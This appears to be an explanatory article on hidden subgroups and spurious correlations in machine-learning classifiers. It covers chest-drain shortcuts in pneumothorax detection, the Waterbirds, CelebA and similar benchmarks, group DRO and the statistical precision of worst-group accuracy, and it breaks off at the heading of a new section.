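# Hidden subgroups and spurious correlations: measuring model reliability when subgroup labels are unknown

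## What is a hidden subgroup, and how can an accurate classifier fail one?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. For example, it might label a chest X-ray "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax", or a photograph "waterbird" or "landbird". Developers train it on labelled examples and then count its mistakes on a test set, which consists of labelled examples they kept out of training. They usually report average accuracy, the share of test examples that the classifier gets right.

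Core features are the properties of an input that determine its label, such as the shape of a bird. A spurious attribute correlates with the label in the data but does not determine it. For example, waterbirds tend to appear in front of water, and researchers built this correlation into a widely used benchmark called Waterbirds. But a duck on a lawn is still a waterbird. A classifier that relies mainly on water will label most photographs of waterbirds correctly but mislabel the duck.

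A subgroup consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the attribute, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four subgroups. Waterbirds on water and landbirds on land are the majority subgroups, because most birds appear on the matching background. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are the minority subgroups. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the subgroup it handles worst, and it is easy to compute if someone has recorded the background of every photograph. If nobody has, the subgroups are hidden. The classifier may still fail on one of them, but the dataset doesn't record which examples belong to it.

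Average accuracy can hide such a failure almost completely. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of the examples in a large group, which makes up 95% of the test set, and on 40% of the examples in the remaining 5%. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 96%. A classifier that is 96% accurate on both groups would have about the same average. If accuracy in the small group fell from 40% to zero, the average would drop by only two percentage points.

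Training usually works on an average too. The ordinary method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the classifier to minimise the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a numerical penalty for wrong or hesitant predictions. In the example above, classifying the large group perfectly would add about as much to average accuracy as raising the small group's accuracy from 40% to 59%. *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with four clusters of points in a plane, one large and one small for each of two classes. ERM finds a diagonal line between the large clusters that leaves the small ones on the wrong side, although a horizontal line would be more accurate on the worst-off cluster. The same can happen inside a neural network, whose earlier layers turn the input into a vector of numbers, called the representation,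 from which the last layer makes the prediction. Even if the representation contains all the information needed to classify the rare cases, a last layer trained with ERM can still misclassify them.

### Hidden stratification in medical images

The best-known real case comes from radiology. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) started from the fact that diagnostic labels are coarse. "Lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, some central and some at the edge of the lung, and a dataset that stores only the diagnosis doesn't record these differences. They used the term "hidden stratification" for data that contains unrecognised subsets like these, which may affect training, measured performance and eventually patients. The term is broader than "hidden subgroup" as defined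 above, because a subset can differ from the rest of its class for reasons unrelated to a spurious attribute.

Their paper describes three ways of measuring the effect, all of which need extra work only on the test set. One is schema completion, in which an expert decides in advance which subsets matter and labels the test examples accordingly. A professional body could agree on such a list. Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, later asked for something similar, with every relevant subset evaluated separately and large enough for a statistically meaningful result. The weakness of schema completion is that the list contains only the subsets its author thought of. A new treatment that leaves a new kind of mark on the image can also make the list obsolete.

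Oakden-Rayner and her colleagues tried schema completion on pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, using a network that detected hip fractures with a ROC AUC of 0.994. ROC AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A radiologist labelled the fractures by location and appearance. Sensitivity, the share of real fractures that the network found, was 98.1% across all 643 fractures. It was 91.1% on the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% on the 38 fractures that the radiologist judged subtle. Both shortfalls were statistically significant, but the groups were small, and the network missed only about seven cervical fractures and about four subtle ones.

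A second dataset, MURA, contains limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". A network trained on 13,942 cases reached an AUC of 0.91 on 714 held-out cases, but its AUC was 0.98 on abnormal cases with surgical hardware and 0.76 on those with degenerative joint disease. Rarity cannot explain the low score, because degenerative disease was the most common of the relabelled subsets (43%, against 11% for hardware). Bad labels are a likelier explanation, since a radiologist who reviewed the dataset found that only 60% of the degenerative cases had been labelled abnormal. The visible signs of the disease are also slight. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this failure unlikely to matter in a clinic, because degenerative disease is seldom an urgent or surprising finding.

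The chest-drain result came from error auditing, in which an expert looks for patterns in a model's mistakes. The auditor doesn't need a list of subsets beforehand, but may miss a rare subset because it contributes too few mistakes. The model, a standard image network called DenseNet-121, was trained on CXR14, a public set of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The images are labelled for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse. A radiologist reviewing the errors saw that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. She then labelled the test set for drains. ROC AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, in line with the published figure for this kind of network, but 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without. Since 80% of the positive cases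 had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on those cases. Positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that are correct, was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. The AUCs are a fairer comparison, because positive predictive value falls anyway when positive cases are scarcer.

A drain is a treatment, so a patient who has one has already been diagnosed. A treated pneumothorax is usually benign, but an untreated one can kill. The model therefore did best on patients whose doctors had already acted and worst on those for whom an alarm would have been useful. A regulator who saw only the 0.87 could have approved the system for detecting untreated cases, where it was weakest.

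The last of their methods, algorithmic measurement, uses a program to search for subsets. They ran k-means, which divides points into k clusters around k centres, on the representations of all test images within one class, for k from 2 to 5. For each k they took the two clusters of more than 100 images that differed most in error rate, and from these pairs they kept the one whose centres lay farthest apart. In the pneumothorax class, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, a difference that a person looking through the two sets would easily notice. The method failed on MURA, where hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%. The team knew about the drains before clustering, so the success on CXR14 shows that clustering can recover a known subgroup, which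 is easier than finding an unknown one. Sohoni and colleagues built a training method on clustering a year later, and many others have followed.

### When is a spurious attribute to blame?

The 2019 paper lists low prevalence, inaccurate labels, faint visual features and spurious correlation as conditions under which a subset does badly. Spurious correlation differs from the other three because a spurious attribute makes the evidence in a minority subgroup favour the wrong answer. It should also cause both missed disease in patients without the attribute and false alarms in healthy patients who have it. A subtle hip fracture, by contrast, is hard to see, but nothing in the image is misleading, and more examples or more careful labels might help.

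By that standard, the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 only suggests that the model relies on drains. Doctors may prefer to drain large pneumothoraces, which are easier to see. In that case, even a model that ignored drains would show a gap. Ruling this out requires knowing the size of each pneumothorax and having negative cases with drains.

In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) tested a public version of CheXNet, a DenseNet trained on the same CXR14 data, on X-rays of patients lying on their backs at a Munich hospital. The test set included 1,476 patients with a pneumothorax on one side and 4,782 with none, 627 of whom had a chest tube. When the model had to separate drained pneumothoraces from negatives without tubes, its AUC was between 0.80 and 0.875, depending on pneumothorax size. When it had to separate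 undrained pneumothoraces from negatives with tubes, its AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.59. Size cannot explain the drop, because tubes were roughly as common with small pneumothoraces as with large ones, and even undrained pneumothoraces wider than 2 cm gave an AUC of only 0.55, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A chest tube in a patient without a pneumothorax seems to have raised the model's score about as much as an undrained pneumothorax did.

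In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (September 2026) produced a larger effect by building the correlation into the data. They trained a DenseNet-121 by ERM on X-rays in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the others had none. The AUC was 0.995 on test images of patients who had both a drain and pneumothorax or neither, but 0.23 on images of patients who had only one of the two. An AUC of 0.23 is far below chance and means that the model ranked a drained patient without pneumothorax above an undrained patient with it in more than three pairs out of four. The drain labels came from another network, and Kina and Petersen kept only the images on which it was most confident, so the drains were probably more conspicuous than usual. Adjusting the scores separately for patients with and without drains brought both AUCs to 0.73, but this requires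 knowing whether each new image shows a drain, which is unknown when the subgroup is hidden.

### Later tests of chest X-ray systems

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) also found the drain gap in CheXpert, a collection from another hospital. Two data science students labelled the drains, and the team trained networks on 4,000 to 24,000 of the images. They then measured how well the networks distinguished pneumothoraces, with and without drains, from drain-free images without a pneumothorax. With the largest training set, the AUC was 0.85 for pneumothoraces with drains, 0.77 for those without and 0.81 for an even mixture. On images from CXR14, the same models had a wider gap, with AUCs of 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without. More training data narrowed the gap on CheXpert only slightly, from 0.10 with 4,000 images to 0.08 with 24,000.

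The problem persisted in vision-language models, which learn by matching images with text such as radiology reports. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these models without further training. Five did better on pneumothorax with drains than without, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted precision-recall measure. The exception, CXR-CLIP, is weak counterevidence because its AUC for pneumothorax on another dataset was 0.45, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

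In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (August 2026) trained simple linear classifiers on the representations of MedCLIP, one of the same six models, and found similar AUCs for patients with drains (0.840) and without (0.812). This small gap is compatible with heavy reliance on drains. Everyone in the drain subgroup has a drain, whether or not they have pneumothorax, so within that subgroup a drain cannot help a classifier tell who has the condition. The drain labels are also a problem. A network supplied them for patients without pneumothorax, and when the team inspected five images by eye, three labelled drain-free had a drain. The same labels put drains in nearly half of the patients without pneumothorax, compared with 13% in the Munich cohort.

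Some developers have tried to remove the effect through training. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, had annotators outline the pneumothorax in the training images, so that the network learned where the disease was as well as whether it was present. An earlier prototype, with outlines for 47% of its positive training cases, scored 0.767 on drained and 0.601 on undrained pneumothoraces. The final version, with outlines for all of them, scored 0.892 and 0.831, and the difference was no longer significant for pneumothoraces wider than 1 cm. The final version also trained on images from additional hospitals, including a few from the hospital where it was tested, so the outlines may not account for all of the improvement. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) describes a related approach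 from IBM, in which the system first isolates the lungs and then examines the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax. It reported comparable performance with and without tubes. A simpler option is to exclude drained patients altogether, as in *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray*, where two systems reached AUCs above 0.94. Excluding these patients removes the shortcut but doesn't show how the systems would perform on the many hospital patients who have a drain.

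Published evidence suggests that products on the market fail mostly on subtle findings. In *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested four tools on 2,040 patients from Danish hospitals. AUCs for pneumothorax were 0.89 to 0.97, but sensitivity for small pneumothoraces and small collections of fluid ranged from 9% to 94%. In *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023) at the company Annalise.ai checked their own product for hidden stratification on another task, judging whether catheters and tubes had been placed correctly. It performed well on most types of device and worst on a thin catheter that is hard to see. All ten of the badly placed breathing tubes it missed were in patients with a second device in the gullet, which Tang and colleagues flagged as a possible hidden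 subset. Ten cases are too few to confirm this, particularly as patients on a ventilator often have a feeding tube anyway.

The most direct check of a commercial product for the drain effect is *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, March 2026), which tested Fujifilm's CXR-AID on emergency and intensive-care patients in Tokyo, using CT scans as the reference standard. The software found 34 of 50 pneumothoraces with a chest tube (68%) and 42 of 64 without one (66%). Medical devices caused only 2 of its 19 false alarms, while skin folds caused 10. The study covered one hospital and 114 pneumothoraces, so it could have missed a moderate effect, but it should have detected a gap like the one found in 2019. Size made far more difference than the presence of a chest tube. After adjustment for repeated measurements on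 the same patients, sensitivity was 97% for pneumothoraces deeper than 35 mm and 45% for the rest.

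## What do the standard benchmarks measure, and how far can they be trusted?

Researchers in the Tokyo study of Fujifilm's software could compare patients with and without a chest tube because they knew who had one. Research on training methods needs the same kind of information, and most of it relies on a few public datasets that record the relevant attribute for every example. Researchers can withhold the attribute from a training algorithm and still use it to score the trained model. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defined the subgroups now used in three of the most common benchmarks, Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI.

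### Four benchmarks and their subgroups

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenery from another dataset. The bird photographs come from CUB, which covers 200 species and includes the outline of every bird. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background. Its 4,795 images include 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land.

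Unlike the training set, the test set and the validation set (which researchers use to choose settings such as the length of training) have half of each class on each background. Sagawa and colleagues wanted enough test images of waterbirds on land for a stable score. The test set has 642 among its 5,794 images, according to the counts in *SAGE* (2026), whereas the training proportions would have given only about 68. To report an average that still reflects the training data, Sagawa and colleagues weight each subgroup's test accuracy by its share of the training set, which is only 1.2% for waterbirds on land.

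CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell blond hair from any other colour, and the spurious attribute is gender, which annotators recorded as male or female. The correlation occurs naturally, with women making up about 94% of the blond people in the training set. People with other hair colours divide almost evenly into 71,629 women and 66,874 men. Only 24% of the women are blond, so a classifier using gender alone would do best to answer "not blond" for everyone. Gender can only make a classifier less likely to answer "blond" for a man. The smallest subgroup is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images and 180 test images.

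MultiNLI is a text benchmark in which the model must decide whether the first of two sentences entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers produced the data, and its contradictions often contain a negation. Sagawa and colleagues therefore defined the attribute as whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Three labels and two attribute values make six subgroups. The smallest, with 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, contains entailed sentences with a negation, such as "The shop is never open on Sundays" after "The shop closes every Sunday".

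Colored MNIST is the most artificial of the four benchmarks. It uses images of handwritten digits, with one label for 0 to 4 and another for 5 to 9. Arjovsky and colleagues, who introduced it in 2019, flipped 25% of the labels at random and then coloured the digits so that colour correlated with the resulting labels. The training data are split into two environments in which the correlation differs in strength. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data. A classifier that uses colour alone is right about 85% of the time in training, while one that uses shape alone can be right at most 75% of the time because of the flipped labels. The spurious attribute is therefore the better predictor during training, whereas in Waterbirds the bird's shape is, in principle, enough for a perfect score.

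ERM learns to rely on the colour. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), its average accuracy on the test data was 12.9%, and its accuracy on the worst subgroup was 3.4%. Scores on Colored MNIST are not always comparable between papers. *ProME* (2026), for example, uses a version in which the label depends on whether the digit is odd or even.

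### Ordinary training and group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on each benchmark with ERM, using ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. On Waterbirds, average test accuracy was 97.3%, but worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The corresponding figures were 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI. On the training examples, accuracy was at least 99.9% even in the worst group. The Waterbirds network had fitted its 56 training images of waterbirds on land almost perfectly, but it did much worse on new images of the same kind.

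Their remedy was group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Where ERM minimises the average loss over all training examples, group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever subgroup currently has the highest:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ), where L_g(θ) = (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, ℓ is the loss on one example with input x and label y, and the sum runs over the n_g training examples in subgroup g. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each subgroup. At each step it draws examples from a subgroup and multiplies that subgroup's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with their loss. It then rescales all the weights so that they sum to one and adjusts the network in proportion to that subgroup's weight. Training requires a subgroup label for every example, but the finished model makes predictions without them.

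On its own, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9% but made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. A network that fits every training example has almost no training loss in any subgroup, so the highest subgroup loss, which group DRO minimises, is as close to zero as the average and leaves little to correct. Group DRO made a large difference on all three benchmarks only when Sagawa and colleagues also kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large weights (an ℓ2 penalty) or by stopping training early. Worst-group test accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

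| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| ERM, strong penalty | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| ERM, early stopping | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

On the two image benchmarks, the same restrictions made ERM worse. A network that can't fit everything minimizes average loss by fitting the majority subgroups at the expense of the rest. With the strong penalty, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst subgroup correctly, even on the Waterbirds training set.

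Small subgroups also lose more accuracy between training and test. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding C/√n_g to each subgroup's loss, where n_g is the subgroup's size and C is chosen on the validation set, so that training concentrates more on small subgroups. After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached worst-subgroup accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, against 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4% for ERM with a similar search. Its average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than ERM's. Sampling every subgroup equally often gave 88.0% and 83.3% on the image benchmarks, but 64.8% on MultiNLI, slightly worse than ERM.

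One of their supplementary experiments comes closer to the case where the attribute is unknown. They replaced gender in CelebA with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses and smiling. This gave group DRO 64 subgroups to balance, none of them defined by gender. Its accuracy on the worst of the original four subgroups was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it had the right attribute and 37.8% for ERM. A rough guess at the attribute can therefore give most of the improvement over ERM, provided it correlates with the real one. Group DRO also needs examples of the minority subgroups. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.2% with the full training set and 27.6% with the majority subgroups alone.

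### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Seven years later the best scores on these benchmarks are about the same, but methods now need fewer subgroup labels to reach them. In the comparison by Jo and colleagues, the best worst-group accuracies among methods trained with subgroup labels were 90.6% on Waterbirds, 91.0% on CelebA and 73.3% on Colored MNIST, where a classifier that ignores colour can reach at most about 75%. Group DRO was still the best of these methods on Waterbirds. Jo and colleagues' method, POTER, uses subgroup labels only on the validation set and scored 90.9%, 90.4% and 72.5%. ERM scored 62.6%, 47.7% and 3.4%. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) still lists the 2019 figures for group DRO as its reference, 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

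On Waterbirds, even a method that uses subgroup labels only from the validation set gets many labelled minority images. That set is balanced and contains 599 of them, more than twice the 240 in the training set. POTER builds a reference set from such images, gives more weight to training images whose representations lie close to reference images with the same label, and trains once on the reweighted data. Other methods use the validation labels only to choose settings, but that choice can affect results as much as the method does. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, chose ERM's settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set and got 80.1% on Waterbirds, 20 points above the original figure.

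When a subgroup is truly hidden, there are no subgroup labels for training or validation. ERM is the only method in Jo and colleagues' main table that uses neither. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) applies a stricter protocol, in which several methods train without subgroup labels and the final version of the model is evaluated, so that nobody can use the labels to pick a better one. *ProME* also separates methods that have access to validation subgroups from those that don't. A table that mixes the two can make the problem of hidden subgroups look nearly solved.

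### How precise is a worst-group score?

A worst-group score depends on the examples in one subgroup, however large the rest of the test set is. If a model gets a share p of n examples right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. For 50 examples and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 0.069, so the interval runs from about 46% to 74%.

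The image benchmarks are more precise than this, but not precise enough to rank the top methods. With 642 waterbirds on land, the interval is about 4 points either way at 60% accuracy and about 2 points at 91%. With 180 blond men, it is about 7 points at 41% and 4 points at 90%. The 2019 gap between ERM and group DRO is far larger than these intervals. But the 0.3-point difference between POTER and group DRO on Waterbirds amounts to two photographs, if waterbirds on land are the worst subgroup for both, and the 0.6-point difference between POTER and the best method on CelebA amounts to one photograph of a blond man.

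Comparing two models on the same images is somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest, because both tend to fail on the same difficult images. But the "±" figures in many tables, including those of Joshi and colleagues and *Peel, Don't Whack*, describe the variation between training runs with different random starting points. All runs use the same test images, so they don't show how much the score would change with a new sample of images.

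Taking the minimum of several noisy accuracies also biases the worst-group score downward. If a model's true accuracy is 60% on each of four subgroups, and the test set has 50 examples of each, the expected worst-group score is about one standard error below the true value, or 53%. With 16 such subgroups it is about 48%. A model with no weak subgroup would therefore appear to have one. The bias is smaller when one subgroup is much worse than the others, because chance then seldom changes which is lowest, so it hardly affects the ERM results on Waterbirds. It matters more for methods that have nearly equalised accuracy across subgroups.

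Differences between laboratories are larger than any of this. Group DRO scored 91.4% on Waterbirds in 2019, 90.6% in the table of Jo and colleagues, 85.7% in that of Joshi and colleagues, 84.8% in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024), and 82.2% in the background-swapping paper. These scores span nine points, presumably because the laboratories used different settings and searched for them differently. A new method that beats group DRO by two or three points in its own paper may only have been tuned more carefully.

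### Label errors

Waterbirds takes its labels from CUB, where about 4% are wrong according to *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020). Most of these errors are probably harmless, because a gull labelled as the wrong species of gull is still labelled a waterbird. But if every error swapped a waterbird and a landbird, about 26 of the 642 test images of waterbirds on land would be mislabelled. A model with 91% accuracy on these images gets about 58 wrong, so in this worst case label errors could account for almost half of its mistakes. Jo and colleagues confirm that Waterbirds contains some mislabelled images, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also tests methods on a corrected version. CelebA is also known for noisy labels, according to *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*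 (2025).

Errors in the training labels can do more damage, because the minority subgroups are so small. Jo and colleagues flipped 10% of the Waterbirds training labels at random. About 350 landbirds on land would then be labeled "waterbird", compared with some 50 correctly labeled waterbirds on land. If an algorithm forms its subgroups from these labels, seven out of eight images in the subgroup that matters most, waterbirds on land, are mislabeled. The mislabeled images also have a high loss, so group DRO gives them extra weight. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 72.9%, and to 52.2% when 30% of the labels were wrong. POTER's fell only to 85.3%, but it had a validation set with correct labels.

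Jo and colleagues also confined the label errors to the minority subgroups. KNN-RAD, an earlier method that corrects labels by comparing each example with its neighbours, fell from 88.1% to 7.5% on Waterbirds as the share of wrong labels in those subgroups rose from 10% to 60%. A 60% error rate is extreme, but errors do cluster in real data, as they did among the cases of degenerative joint disease in MURA. A method that does well on the clean benchmarks could mistake such errors for a hidden subgroup.

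### Do the benchmarks agree on which method is best?

Bell and colleagues first compared published scores for a large set of methods and found that the benchmarks rank them differently. The ranking on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with the ranking on CelebA, and negatively with the ranking on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in varied contexts. DFR, which retrains only the last layer on balanced data, ranked first on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++. Saturation can't explain this, because the methods' scores varied by about the same amount on both benchmarks.

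They then proposed three tests that a benchmark should pass. First, ERM should do much worse on some subgroups than on others. Second, different methods should get different scores. Third, the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, a property that they call convergent validity. To decide which benchmarks are similar, they trained one model with ERM and another with extra weight on small subgroups, and compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the correct labels in the worst subgroup:

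K = log [P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ERM model)]

A high K means the worst subgroup is hard mainly because of the spurious correlation, since discouraging the model from using it helps a lot. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 0.80 for Colored MNIST, −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++. A benchmark scores well on convergent validity if it agrees less with other benchmarks as the difference between their K values grows.

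Waterbirds and Citybirds tied for the highest score on this test, 0.41, followed by CelebA with 0.34. Colored MNIST got 0.24 and MultiNLI −0.04, which Bell and colleagues counted as a failure. ImageNetBG, a version of ImageNet-9, failed all three tests. Waterbirds probably scored high partly because it resembles Citybirds, which Bell and colleagues made by giving the same birds urban and rural backgrounds. Methods are unlikely to rank very differently on two such similar sets.

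The verdict on MultiNLI is also open to doubt. Bell and colleagues note that K depends on the model and that values from ResNet and BERT can't be compared, yet most of the benchmarks on their list consist of images. The 2019 results also show that group DRO improves worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 11 points, so there is a weakness for methods to fix. The low score does suggest that a good result on MultiNLI is weak evidence of how a method will do on images. Bell and colleagues don't blame the dataset, whose creators never intended it for this purpose.

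On this reading, Waterbirds and NICO++ conflict because their values of K are far apart. The two measure different things, and a method that counteracts a strong spurious correlation may not help where subgroups are hard for other reasons. Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to calculate K for their own data and pick the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. This beat choosing the method with the best overall average on five of eight datasets, though often only slightly (87.4% against 87.2% on CelebA, for example). It did worse on MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, with 72.3% against 75.9%. Practitioners whose subgroups are hidden can't follow this advice, because calculating K requires subgroup labels.

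Bell and colleagues also argue that CelebA should not be used as a benchmark at all, because it treats gender as a binary that an outside annotator can identify from a face. This objection is separate from validity, on which CelebA does well.

### What harder suites change

Each of the four benchmarks has one spurious attribute, which its designers knew beforehand. In Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, the designers also set the strength of the correlation. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticises such benchmarks for covering a narrow task with subgroups known in advance, and *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) says that some earlier ones have become too easy. The benchmarks also don't test for variation within a subgroup. When the 2025 paper on hierarchical ambiguity sets changed the mix of species in the minority subgroups of Waterbirds, most existing methods lost a notable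 amount of worst-group accuracy, even though the four subgroups had stayed the same.

Newer suites address some of these problems. Spawrious contains about 152,000 computer-generated photographs of dogs. In its harder versions, several breeds share several backgrounds, so no single background indicates a single breed. In UrbanCars, both the background and an object next to the car correlate with whether it is an urban or a country car. Earlier research on UrbanCars found that reducing a model's reliance on one of these attributes often increases its reliance on the other.

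Joshi and colleagues added two datasets under the name SpuCo. SpuCoAnimals uses natural photographs of landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs, each with a typical background. SpuCoSun reverses the roles of object and background. Its classes are four kinds of place, such as residential or recreational, and the attribute is an object that an image generator added, such as a watermelon or a golf ball. In its fast version, 98.5% of the images in each class contain that class's usual object. The team trained more than 5,000 models and chose settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table gives their worst-group test accuracies in per cent, with the best method in each category.

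| Benchmark | Classes | Subgroups | ERM | Best without training subgroup labels | Best with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 80.1 | 91.6 | 90.3 |
| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 78.7 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 56.8 | 81.9 | 84.3 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 39.0 | 66.5 | 70.1 |
| SpuCoSun | 4 | 16 | 29.3 | 68.7 | 69.9 |

Methods reach about 90% accuracy on the worst subgroup only on the simple benchmarks. Even with full subgroup labels, the best method gets about 16% of the worst subgroup wrong on UrbanCars and about 30% on SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun. Subgroup labels on the training data add only one to four percentage points on the four benchmarks where they help, though all these methods had subgroup labels on the validation data. Joshi and colleagues found that sampling equally from every subgroup beat group DRO on four of the five datasets, whereas Sagawa and colleagues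 had found the reverse on Waterbirds.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy grows with the number of subgroups, from less than 5 points with four subgroups to 18 with sixteen. They concede that no controlled experiment can isolate this factor, because adding subgroups changes other things too. Part of the growth may also come from sampling error, because the lowest measured accuracy tends to fall below the true worst-group accuracy, and tends to fall further below it when there are more subgroups. SpuCoSun has about 250 test images per subgroup, and if a model were 70% accurate on all sixteen, the lowest measured accuracy would still be about 65% on average.

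A more controlled comparison varies how quickly a network learns the attribute. SpuCoSun has two versions that differ only in the added objects. In the fast version, the object in a recreational scene is always a golf ball, while in the slow version it may be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball. The slow version was easier for ERM, with a worst-group accuracy of 29.3% against 21.9%, but harder for two of the three methods that infer subgroups from an ERM model. JTT, which retrains with extra weight on the examples that a first model got wrong, fell from 63.5% to 55.8%, and SPARE, which clusters a network's outputs early in training, fell from 66.3% to 62.2%. The third method, EIIL, did slightly better on the slow version. JTT and SPARE both assume that the first model relies almost entirely on the attribute. Waterbirds and CelebA can't reveal this weakness because, according to Joshi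 and colleagues, networks learn the attributes in those datasets very early.

### The case for the simple benchmarks

One defence of Waterbirds is that its artificiality makes it useful. Because its designers control the backgrounds, they can produce as many waterbirds on land as a test requires, which no one can do with blond men in CelebA. Other researchers can also vary one factor at a time. When Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds, K rose, and when they used noise to make the backgrounds less useful, K fell, as it should if the benchmark measures difficulty due to a spurious correlation. An algorithm designed to find unknown subgroups also needs a test with a known answer, because there is little reason to trust it on hospital data if it can't find the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

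Strong correlations also occur in real data. Most of the pneumothorax cases in CXR14 had a drain, and CheXpert, another set of real chest X-rays, has a K of 1.35, almost the same as Waterbirds. This supports using Waterbirds to test whether a method can counteract one dominant attribute. It gives weaker support for using Waterbirds to choose between methods that all score about 90%, because the results on two photographs can change their order.

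The harder suites also come with an attribute label for every test and validation image, so in this important respect they are no closer to the problem of hidden subgroups. Joshi and colleagues found that even within the recommended ranges, the worst settings reached at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy of the best ones. They could tell good settings from bad because their validation images had subgroup labels, which a developer with hidden subgroups doesn't have.

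## Why does ordinary training come to rely on a spurious attribute?

ERM does badly on the minority subgroups of the standard benchmarks, although its objective has no term for background, gender or colour. A model with only two features shows one reason, and its figures can be calculated with just a table of the normal distribution.

### A two-feature model

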